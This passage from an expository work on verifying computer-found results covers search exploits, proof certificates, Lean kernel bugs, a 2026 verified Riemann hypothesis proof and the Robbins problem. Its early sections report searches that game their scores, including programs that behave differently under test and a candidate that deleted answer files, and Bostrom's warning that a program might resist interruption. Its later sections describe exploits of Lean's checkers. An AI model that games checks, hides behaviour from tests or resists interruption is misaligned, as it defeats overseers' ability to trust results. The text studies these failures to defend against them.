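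Suppose that one candidate in a million exploits a bug and gets a perfect score, while the best legitimate solutions score slightly lower. A search that tries 1,000 candidates at random looks safe only because its chance of finding the bug is about 0.1 per cent. A search that tries 10 million has a chance of over 99.99 per cent, and if it finds the exploit it will return it, because it keeps the candidate with the highest score.

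Lehman and colleagues think that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the designer wanted. If so, even a weak search will find the loophole, as GenProg did with the empty list. A more powerful search then adds little risk from that loophole, but it may find others that are harder to reach. How much the risk grows depends on how many loopholes remain and how well they score. The designer doesn't know this in advance, because they would have closed any loopholes they knew about.

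Bostrom also warned that a sufficiently sophisticated program might plan how to search, and that its plan might include getting more computing power or preventing people from interrupting the search. To do this, the program must be able to affect the world outside the problem and work out that doing so would help, which requires much more than a large number of candidates. AI agents that can use computers meet at least the first condition.

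### Tighter criteria, fewer candidates and inspection

The most direct reply to Bostrom is to improve the criterion. For a sorting program, we can require that the output be in order, contain each number exactly as often as the input does, and appear within a time limit. This rules out the empty list for any input that contains a number. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led GenProg to real repairs. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only if it worked on all of them.

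This reply is strongest when people can state the whole purpose, as they can for sorting, and weaker when they discover parts of the purpose only by seeing them violated. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which their model of the forces did not rule out. They corrected the model, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The war game that Wiener imagined would be harder still, because its rules for victory would have to capture everything a country wants from a war.

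A designer can also restrict which candidates the search considers. If Thompson had allowed only circuits that followed the usual rules of digital design, the search could not have relied on stray effects between cells, but the resulting circuit would probably have needed more cells. Bird and Layzell describe the same trade-off, in which constraints make evolved circuits easier to understand but rule out the unconventional designs that made the method attractive.

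Searching in a simulation is another restriction, since a circuit can't pick up radio waves that the simulation leaves out. But the simulation can have faults. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once got nearly perfect scores. The software was applying forces so large that the number overflowed in the computer's memory and came out as zero, so the simulation recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

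The last reply is to inspect a result before using it. This worked in many of the cases above, often with little effort. An oscilloscope revealed the radio, and Krcah only had to watch his creatures. Lehman and colleagues also describe an optical system that met its formal specification with a lens more than 20 metres thick. Anyone who read the design could see that it was useless.

Inspection is less reliable when a candidate behaves differently during the test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because some programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs. He made the test inputs random, like those outside the test, but some programs then performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the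 time, which gave them a chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking how fast programs copied themselves in normal conditions.

Inspecting the final result can also come too late, because testing a candidate may have side effects. In another experiment with GenProg, the score measured how closely a candidate program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

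## Checking a conclusion without following the search

When people test a candidate program by running it, the program can interfere with the test, as GenProg's candidate did when it deleted the answer files. A certificate is data that a program produces along with its answer so that a simpler program, the checker, can confirm the answer without repeating the search. Certificates avoid the danger of interference because the checker reads them without running them.

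Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. Dividing by each prime in order, starting from 2, would confirm this only on the 23rd attempt. If the program also outputs 83 × 97, a single multiplication confirms it. The check is the same whether the program found these factors by trial and error, by luck, or by noticing that 8,051 = 90² − 7².

Checking a conclusion is easier than finding it because most of the choices a search makes turn out not to help, and the certificate leaves those out. When Vampire solved the group exercise, it generated 203 formulas, but a checker would need to read only the 26 in the proof. This advantage may have limits, since computer scientists suspect that some formulas without a solution have no short certificate in any format, although nobody has proved this.

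### A certificate for four clauses

If a SAT solver finds that a formula has a solution, the solution is the certificate. Anyone can put the values into the clauses and see whether each one comes out true. If the solver finds that there is no solution, it has no such object to show, and its certificate has to rule out every assignment at once. Take these four clauses:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or c
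- not a or not c

A solver reports that no choice of true and false for a, b and c satisfies all four. Its certificate has two lines:

1. a
2. contradiction

To check line 1, the checker assumes the opposite, that a is false. The clause "a or b" then forces b to be true, and "a or not b" forces b to be false. Since b can't be both, a is true in any solution, and the checker adds "a" to the list as a fifth clause.

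For line 2, the checker starts from the five clauses it now has. Since a is true, "not a or c" forces c to be true and "not a or not c" forces c to be false. This time the checker reached a contradiction without making any assumptions, so the original four clauses have no solution.

The checker looks for clauses in which all options but one are ruled out and fills in the last one, without ever guessing. If the solver had left out line 1, the checker would have rejected line 2, because none of the four original clauses forces a value by itself, even though the formula would still have had no solution. Rejection therefore shows only that the certificate fails to establish the answer, which may still be correct.

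### The Boolean Pythagorean triples

Three variables have only eight possible assignments, so a person could try them all. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used the same kind of certificate for a problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. Graham had asked whether people could colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour.

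To write the problem as clauses, let xₙ be true if the number n is red. For the triple 3, 4, 5, the clause "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" prevents all three numbers from being blue, and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅" prevents all three from being red. Each of the roughly 9,500 triples among the numbers up to 7,825 gives two such clauses, so the formula has about 19,000 clauses.

The numbers up to 7,824 have a valid colouring, and that colouring is the certificate. A short program can check in moments that every triple contains both colours. The three researchers had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, where 2⁷⁸²⁵ is a number with 2,356 digits, to show that the numbers up to 7,825 have no valid colouring.

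One solver, guided by a specially tuned heuristic, split the problem into a million cases by choosing some numbers and fixing their colours in different ways. Another kind of solver then refuted each of these partial colourings. The work took about two days on 800 processor cores. Each refutation came with a certificate, but the full proof also needed a part showing that every colouring falls under one of the cases, because correct refutations aren't enough if the cases leave out some colourings.

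Heule, Kullmann and Marek's computer proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem came to almost 200 terabytes. They ran it through a checker and published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. The proof uses a format called DRAT, which also allows steps that don't follow from the formula's clauses, as long as those steps can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. This makes proofs shorter, but the checker is more complicated than one that only accepts steps that follow from the clauses.

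Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp addressed two remaining doubts. The first was that the checker might contain a mistake, so they used a different one, derived from a definition they had proved correct in Coq, and it also accepted the proof. The second was that the formula might not express Graham's problem, in which case even a correct refutation would not have settled that problem. In later work they proved in Coq that if the formula has no solution, the colouring is impossible.

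### How a kernel accepts a proof

Certificates of this kind work for problems expressible as a finite list of clauses. Most mathematics concerns infinite collections and needs a richer language, such as that of a proof assistant. In their lecture *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) present the proof assistant Lean as another certificate system, in which a small trusted kernel checks proofs whose sources need not be trusted.

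In Lean, a proof is an object, and every object has a type. The type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel works out the type of a proposed proof and compares it with the claim. Take the claim "if p and q, then q and p". A proof of it is a recipe that turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". One such recipe is: call the given proof h, take its second half, take its first half, and join them in that order. The kernel checks it as follows:

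1. By assumption, h is a proof of "p and q".
2. By the rule for "and", the second half of h is a proof of q, and the first half is a proof of p.
3. By the same rule, joining them in that order gives a proof of "q and p".
4. The recipe therefore has the type "if p and q, then q and p". This matches the claim, so the kernel accepts it.

If the recipe had joined the halves in their original order, its type would have been "if p and q, then p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it as a mismatch. Once the kernel accepts a theorem, later proofs can use it as a single step, so checking even an enormous library is a long series of small comparisons.

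People rarely write proofs in such detail. They type commands that call other programs to fill in the steps, or they let a language model write everything. These programs may contain mistakes, but the kernel normally rejects the faulty proofs that result. Only the kernel has to be right, so its developers try to keep it small enough for people to inspect.

A small kernel is also easier to write from scratch. In June 2026 Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, listed several versions by different programmers. The official one is in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn are in Rust, and lean4lean is in Lean itself. A public website hosts them, and anyone can submit another. When two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

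Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for using separately written proof checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. If each of two checkers had a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a certain bad proof, and their faults were independent, the chance that both would accept it is 1 in 10,000. The calculation fails if both programmers misunderstood the same rule, or if someone looks for a proof that exploits a different bug in each checker.

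### Soundness bugs in 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something that doesn't follow from the rules. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable. Suppose the checker accepts both A and "not A". For any statement P, "A or P" follows from A, and P then follows from "A or P" and "not A".

Lean's early record was good, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes the checker lean4lean. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything except the kernel, which they extended to make it faster, for example with built-in arithmetic for large numbers. They introduced some soundness bugs in the process. The old outside checkers also stopped working after the rewrite, so Lean had none for a time.

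In the summer of 2026 people found several more bugs. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting it required a malicious program in the proof file, running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended defence, which tests whether a suspect file proves a given statement.

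The next one was more serious. According to the developers' timeline in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we always reach 1. Kumar's files contained no gap that Lean would flag, but the proof relied on a fault in the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the fault. The developers published a fix an hour later.

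The fault was that the kernel did not check what people supplied for a parameter that a data type's definition never uses, so it could accept nonsense there. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that exploiting this worked even against comparator. The checker nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents but less well against someone who knows which checkers to expect.

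The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists five soundness problems, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could let a false proof pass comparator unless an outside checker such as nanoda also ran.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault that the security company Trail of Bits found outside the kernel. The fault involved a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. With this option, the company's researchers proved that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and from this contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a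 few lines.

The editor showed the usual ticks beside their proof, but Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. For this theorem, the option had added a fourth axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, so anyone who looked at the list would have known to be careful.

People found these bugs by looking for them, and there is no sign that any of the bugs had affected honest mathematics. But the AlphaEvolve experiments showed that a search can exploit loopholes in a verifier even when nobody intends to cheat. A proof from a powerful search therefore calls for the same precautions as a proof from a stranger who wants to deceive. Lean's users were already worried about deliberate deception. In a discussion among the Lean community (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone earlier proposed recording verified proofs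 in a kind of blockchain, other users immediately replied with ways to cheat it.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Even a perfect kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The formal statement, which someone writes in the proof assistant's language, may differ from the claim people have in mind. This could easily happen with the Riemann hypothesis, for example.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

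ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where s is a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a proper value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to any given size never strays far from a known estimate.

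Suppose someone stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and defined ζ(s) by the infinite sum alone. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, assigns 0 to a divergent infinite sum, so ζ(1/4) would be 0. This version of the hypothesis would be false, and anyone could disprove it in a few lines without learning anything about prime numbers.

Mistakes in the other direction make a hard claim trivial. If ζ were a placeholder that always equals 1, it would have no zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis would hold because there would be no zeros to check. In May 2025 Mauro González announced on a Lean forum (*MENTA v6*, González 2025) that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the hypothesis and verified it with no gaps in the proof. He asked for feedback, and within five minutes Michael Rothgang quoted a comment in the code that labelled the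 zeta function as a stub. Even if a kernel accepts a proof about a stub, the proof establishes nothing about Riemann's function.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the real function in Mathlib and stated the hypothesis for it. In words, Mathlib's version is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

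Riemann's version doesn't include the condition s ≠ 1. The formal version needs a value at 1 because Lean requires the library to assign one, although the true function has none there, and the condition excludes that point. The assigned value is not zero, so the condition changes nothing, but a reader has to know this to be sure. A proof from the same project is also indirect evidence that the underlying definitions are right. Loeffler and Stoll proved Dirichlet's theorem that sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … contain infinitely many primes, and they would probably have failed if they had defined the functions wrongly.

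### The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's language model. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than a conventional paper, as Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports. Serious work had begun on 6 October, and the breakthrough came on 15 November. A day later the argument also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in sequences like 1, 5, 9, 13.

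Alpöge had chosen the approach, but he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him towards the end. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes a footnote in which he admitted that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". So people had to rely on the files instead of the author's grasp of the argument, which they usually rely on at first when a respected mathematician announces a proof.

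The claim that the proof was 250,000 pages long was a joke, for which Alpöge later apologised, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some newspapers repeated the figure, including Mint in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and The Week in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

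#### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians normally need months to check a proof of this importance. This time an answer came the next day, 21 November, when the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement. The signatories declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified that "both the statement and the proof" of the Riemann hypothesis are correct. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that uses Lean to formalise mathematical proofs, endorsed the joint statement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints it in full.

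They used four criteria from a post on the Xena Project blog, which had appeared eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement is right. Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people reported that they had compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The library proves that statement and not some other one.
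4. The proof is valid according to several checkers.

The third criterion guards against a file that defines its own "RiemannHypothesis", or changes the meaning of a symbol, so that a theorem looks right but means something else. A reader could easily miss this in 17 million lines. The communities wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so none of Alpöge's files could affect it. They then ran two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of a checker called con-leche. Both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement in that file. The joint statement describes this check in detail, although the Hindustan Times article on AI and hard problems, published within days of the release, reported that nobody outside the project had yet done it.

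For the fourth criterion, people exported the proof to a plain file with no executable code, so no program hidden in the Lean sources could interfere with the checkers. This prevented the kind of attack that Hulin's bug would have allowed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. The results below come from accounts of the log and the joint statement.

| Checker | What sets it apart | Reported result |
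|---|---|---|
| nanoda | independent program in Rust | accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof | accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | comes with a similar proof | accepted |
| lean4lean | written in Lean | accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
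| Lean's official kernel | the kernel that Lean users normally run | accepted, though one full run was unfinished on 22 November |

The accounts behind the last row conflict slightly. The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had checked the exported proof. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's log showed a day later that the official kernel was still working through the full export. Someone else may have finished such a run earlier. By then Sutherland had replayed the files through the official kernel one at a time, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The verdict doesn't depend on this run, since the other checkers had already accepted the complete export.

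Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. This rules out both the trick that Trail of Bits had used and the simpler one of assuming the hypothesis somewhere in the files. To test the formal statement further, he checked whether the proof also yields a different claim known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes Sutherland's records, which provide the evidence for the generalised version. This evidence covers Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

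#### Checks by other people

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news reports that someone independently rebuilt the library and obtained an export that matched the original byte for byte. A single article, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026), reports that a team it does not name cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also judged it correct. If this is right, the original was more than 200 times longer than necessary, and people have a much shorter proof to examine.

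A second claim from the same day came as a conventional draft, in which readers have to follow the argument to find a gap. People could run nanoda on Alpöge's export without knowing what a zeta function is. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the draft, by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. Within hours, Vakil said that readers who had used several AI models had reported problems in it. According to Datta, Masullo had called the draft incomplete and had released it early because of Alpöge's announcement.

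#### The Clay Institute's position

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

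In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It raised no doubt about the verification, but it expects the way from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, and it defended the slow pace of its procedure. It acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but maintained that their principles, which concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, still hold.

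The institute had not decided whether Alpöge would get the prize. The Week reports that its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that conversations were continuing. In December, International Business Times Australia noted that no journal had yet published a complete account that people can read. So the institute asks for more than a passed check. Whether a passed check is enough for knowledge is a separate question, tied to the value of understanding.

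### What a passed check still assumes

A passed check shows that a formal statement follows from certain axioms by certain rules, if the checker worked properly. People still have to trust the rules and axioms. *Lean4Lean* cites a result that an earlier version of Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when extended with axioms for certain infinite sets, which are too large for standard set theory to prove they exist. The guarantees for con-leche and con-ron also hold relative to set theory. Nobody can remove this condition altogether, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians expect the 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF to halt, but if it did, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would lose its guarantee, along with most of modern mathematics.

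A fault in the checker is a more realistic worry. Several bugs had turned up only months before Alpöge's release, and there may be others. But to pass, a false proof would have had to exploit a fault in every checker, including two that come with proofs of their own soundness. Those proofs don't rule out every fault, because they concern a checker's definition, while the computer runs a compiled version. The bug that Trail of Bits found was a mismatch of this kind. All the checkers also read an exported file. If the export program mistranslated one of Mathlib's definitions, the same error would affect both Alpöge's theorem and the reference statement, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

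Hardware faults are a smaller concern. A memory fault can flip a 0 to a 1, but it is far more likely to spoil a correct step than to repair an incorrect one. To go unnoticed, the same fault would also have to recur on the machines of the dozens of people who repeat the check. Fewer people have been able to repeat it for the 200-terabyte Pythagorean triples proof, though a second team did so with its own checker.

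Comparator can confirm that two formal statements are identical, but people still have to judge whether the one in Mathlib expresses what Riemann meant. The risk of a wrong statement is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is one sentence long, was public well before anyone had a proof, and uses definitions on which other theorems depend. Most claims that AI systems prove will not have had such scrutiny. If the same system writes both the proof and the definitions in the statement, those definitions may be new, and perhaps nobody has read them. A kernel also doesn't compare the code with any accompanying paper, and the two did not match in the Navier–Stokes case that same autumn.

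## Working out why a machine proof works

A kernel can accept a proof that nobody has read. Anyone who wants to know why the theorem holds has to turn the machine's proof into an argument a person can follow. They may look for steps with a familiar meaning, write out missing details, change the notation, or use the prover to find a better proof. For example, several people reworked the same short proof for the Robbins problem in different ways.

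### The equation and Winker's conditions

In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. If we read + as "or" and n as "not", the third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

The first half amounts to "x and not y" and the second to "x and y", so at least one of them is true exactly when x is. Soon afterwards, Herbert Robbins proposed replacing this equation with one that has one fewer "not":

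n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

A Robbins algebra is any system that satisfies this equation and the two rules about sums. McCune explains in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996) that every Boolean algebra is clearly a Robbins algebra. The question was whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean, which comes down to whether Huntington's equation follows from Robbins's.

The proof would take two lines if we could assume that a double "not" cancels, so that n(n(x)) = x. We would apply n to both sides of Robbins's equation and cancel on the left, which gives

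n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) = n(x).

Replacing x with n(x) and cancelling on the right then gives Huntington's equation. But nobody could derive the cancellation rule from Robbins's equation. Huntington, Robbins, and later Alfred Tarski and his students all failed to solve the problem. Steve Winker's paper *Robbins algebra* (1990) notes that a Robbins algebra that isn't Boolean would have to be infinite, so nobody could find a counterexample by searching through finite cases.

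Winker heard of the problem in 1979. Larry Wos, who worked on theorem provers at Argonne National Laboratory, suggested that he look for extra assumptions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. The cancellation rule is one, and another is that x + x = x for every x. Argonne's provers easily showed that each of these is enough. Winker then proved by hand, using insights from the provers' searches, that either of two much weaker conditions is enough:

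- There are elements C and D for which C + D = C.
- There are elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C).

The second condition is weaker, since it follows from the first. McCune writes in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* that the proofs form a chain, in which each lemma relies on the one before. Winker's work made the prover's task much easier, because the prover now needed only one suitable pair C and D rather than a law that holds for all elements.

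### How EQP found the proof

McCune's prover EQP works only with equations. It has the two rules about sums built in, so it treats a + b + c and c + a + b as the same expression and need not derive one from the other. The drawback is that there may be a huge number of ways to match two sums. In *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, Hurd gives the example of x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which can be matched in 1,044,569 ways. One of EQP's heuristics reduced these to 139. In theory the heuristic could have made EQP miss a proof, but Hurd reports that nobody had seen this happen.

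McCune compared search strategies on a set of equational theorems. *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune, 1997), a book chapter, describes these experiments. It lists the Robbins problem as open, although EQP solved it before the book came out.

*Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes McCune's own account of using EQP to prove the conjecture, which describes many runs. After each one he looked at the output, adjusted the search parameters and tried again, until the search was "well-behaved". Several of these searches succeeded. He called the solution automatic because the user didn't know it beforehand. The online post *breakthrough in AI* quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that McCune gave the conjecture to EQP on 2 October 1996 and that the computer produced a proof on 10 October. McCune said he was "amazed". This version makes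 it sound as if he only had to type in the problem and wait.

In an eight-day run, EQP proved that every Robbins algebra satisfies Winker's second condition. It used about 30 megabytes of memory and kept only equations within a size limit. EQP couldn't yet produce a certificate, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter, an older Argonne prover, to a proof of the same theorem. A simple program then checked Otter's proof.

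### Reading the proof from the end

McCune, in *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, gives a later proof that reaches Winker's first condition instead. Its last line makes sense once we translate it into ordinary logic. Write 2x for x + x, 3x for x + x + x, and so on, and let A stand for n(n(3x) + x). The last line is

A + 2x = 2x.

This is Winker's first condition, with C = 2x and D = A. In a Boolean algebra, 3x is the same as x, so n(3x) + x means "not x, or x", which is always true. Its negation A is therefore always false, and adding "false" to a sum changes nothing. The proof thus constructs an expression that behaves like "false" in at least one sum, without assuming that a Robbins algebra contains such an element.

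Earlier in the proof there are two equations that lead to this line:

n(A + 5x) = n(3x) and n(A + n(3x)) = x.

The first already meets Winker's second condition, with C = 3x and D = A + 2x. The last line follows from these two if we use Robbins's equation twice, in the form n(n(n(p) + q) + n(p + q)) = q:

1. Let p = 3x and q = A + 2x. Then n(p + q) is n(A + 5x), which equals n(3x). This gives n(n(A + n(3x) + 2x) + n(3x)) = A + 2x.
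2. Let p = A + n(3x) and q = 2x. Then n(p) = x, so n(p) + q = 3x. This gives n(n(3x) + n(A + n(3x) + 2x)) = 2x.

The left-hand sides differ only in the order of their terms, so A + 2x = 2x.

A reader who starts at the end of the proof knows what these steps are for. The lines that lead to n(A + 5x) = n(3x) are harder to interpret because they substitute long expressions into Robbins's equation with no obvious aim.

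### What Fitelson, Dahn and Kauffman made clearer

A single line of EQP's fifteen-line proof is easy to check if the reader knows which expressions to substitute, but the printed proof gives only the result of each step and the numbers of the lines it combines. Beeson considered the fifteen lines easy to check, whereas the philosopher Branden Fitelson found some of the substitutions so complicated that he thought people could hardly reconstruct the proof by hand. In 1998 he used Mathematica to write out every step in detail. His version keeps EQP's steps, so readers can see that each line follows but not why anyone would choose those steps.

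In the same year, Ingo Dahn published a revision of the proof that simplified it for human readers. Dahn had worked on ILF, a system that, according to Marciszewski, has tools for restructuring and presenting proofs from several provers. Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, used Dahn's revision, along with work by McCune and Huntington, to write the proof in the proof assistant Mizar so that a computer could check it.

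In *The Robbins problem* (2001), the mathematician Louis Kauffman set out to show that people can fill in and understand the proof found by the computer program EQP. He changed the notation, drawing "not" as a box around an expression so that readers could see how the negations are nested without counting brackets. Corfield (2007), in *Automated Theorem Proving*, quotes him as saying he enjoyed understanding EQP's proof in much the same way as he enjoys a human one.

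Fitelson's version is the most useful for someone stuck on a particular line, and Dahn's for someone who wants to follow the whole argument. Kauffman's shows that some of the difficulty came from the notation rather than the proof itself. In 2003 Allen Mann wrote out a complete proof in a single notation. *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Doty 2010) follows Mann's proof to produce a version for the proof assistant Isabelle.

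A more direct proof is not always easier to understand. Veroff's *Robbins Algebra* (2002) gives a single continuous derivation of Huntington's equation, found with Otter, that does not use the sequence of sufficient conditions. This removes the need for separate lemmas, but it also omits Winker's conditions, which were among the few steps whose purpose people could state. In November 2025 Antoine Chambert-Loir told the Lean community that he had started to formalise the result for fun but that translating it had become "a bit boring".

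### How algebraists rewrite Prover9's proofs

Some mathematicians rework machine proofs regularly. Michael Kinyon studies loops, which are like groups except that the placement of brackets may matter. He and his collaborators have used Otter and its successor Prover9 to solve open problems about loops. In comments on Corfield's post, he describes how he "humanizes" a proof. He goes through it line by line, usually from the end, and looks for lines that follow from something he already knows. He can then skip the prover's derivation of those lines.

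One of Kinyon's examples uses the theorem that, in a Moufang loop, brackets don't matter in any product built from only two elements, although they may matter with three. If Prover9 takes thirty lines to derive (xy)x = x(yx), he can replace them with a reference to the theorem. The prover has only the equations in its input, so it may have to derive each case separately.

Kinyon writes that with enough patience, he gets a proof that people can understand as well as check. But he can't do this for every part of a proof. He and his collaborators proved that loops of a certain kind are Moufang loops, which had been an open problem for 44 years. One lemma in their proof consists only of equation manipulations, and he knows of no higher-level idea that would replace them. He thinks it highly unlikely that a person would have found it. In such cases, he writes, the best one can do is write out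 the steps as cleanly as possible.

Users can also rerun the prover. If a line looks meaningful, they can state it as a lemma, then ask for one proof of the lemma and another that derives the theorem from it. They can supply the lines of an old proof as hints, so that the prover tries similar equations first, and lower the limit on equation length to look for a simpler proof. Robert Veroff developed a related method called proof sketches. The user first adds assumptions that make the problem easy, then uses the steps of the resulting proof as hints for a harder version with fewer assumptions.

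This approach works best in a field with plenty of known theorems that can replace long calculations. Corfield objected that provers succeed mainly in areas that have few links to other fields and where mathematicians have little intuition. Kinyon disagreed, pointing out that loop theory has close links to group theory. He thought provers succeed in loop theory because it is young and few people have worked on it, so it still has open problems that people can state in a form suitable for a prover.

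### The empty property in Gödel's argument

A machine proof may depend on one idea that is easy to explain but hard to find in the output. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used automated provers to study Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, a formal argument for the existence of God. One of the provers, LEO-II, proved that the axioms in Gödel's 1970 manuscript were inconsistent, which nobody had noticed in more than forty years.

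Gödel's argument treats some properties as "positive" without defining the word. The contradiction needs two of his definitions, one of his axioms and a consequence of the others:

- A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.
- Necessary existence is a positive property.
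- For every positive property, there could be something that has it.

Nothing can have the property of being different from itself. This property implies every other property, because there could never be an exception. The first definition therefore makes it an essence of everything. Under the second definition, a thing can have necessary existence only if something must be different from itself. That is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence. But the last two statements imply that something could.

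Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo published this explanation in 2016. They reported that it took them a long time to understand and verify LEO-II's refutation, and that they had to reconstruct it in Isabelle. The prover's output mixed the argument with details of how they had translated Gödel's logic into one that LEO-II could handle. Once they recognised the empty property there, they could state the argument in a few lines that philosophers can check without knowing anything about theorem provers.

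The explanation also shows how to repair the axioms. The logician Dana Scott had used a slightly different definition of essence, which adds that a thing must have its own essence. Nothing has the empty property, so it is not an essence of anything under Scott's definition. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used another program to confirm that Scott's axioms are consistent. Readers had known that the two definitions differed, but not that the difference determined whether the axioms were consistent.

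### Twenty-two million implications

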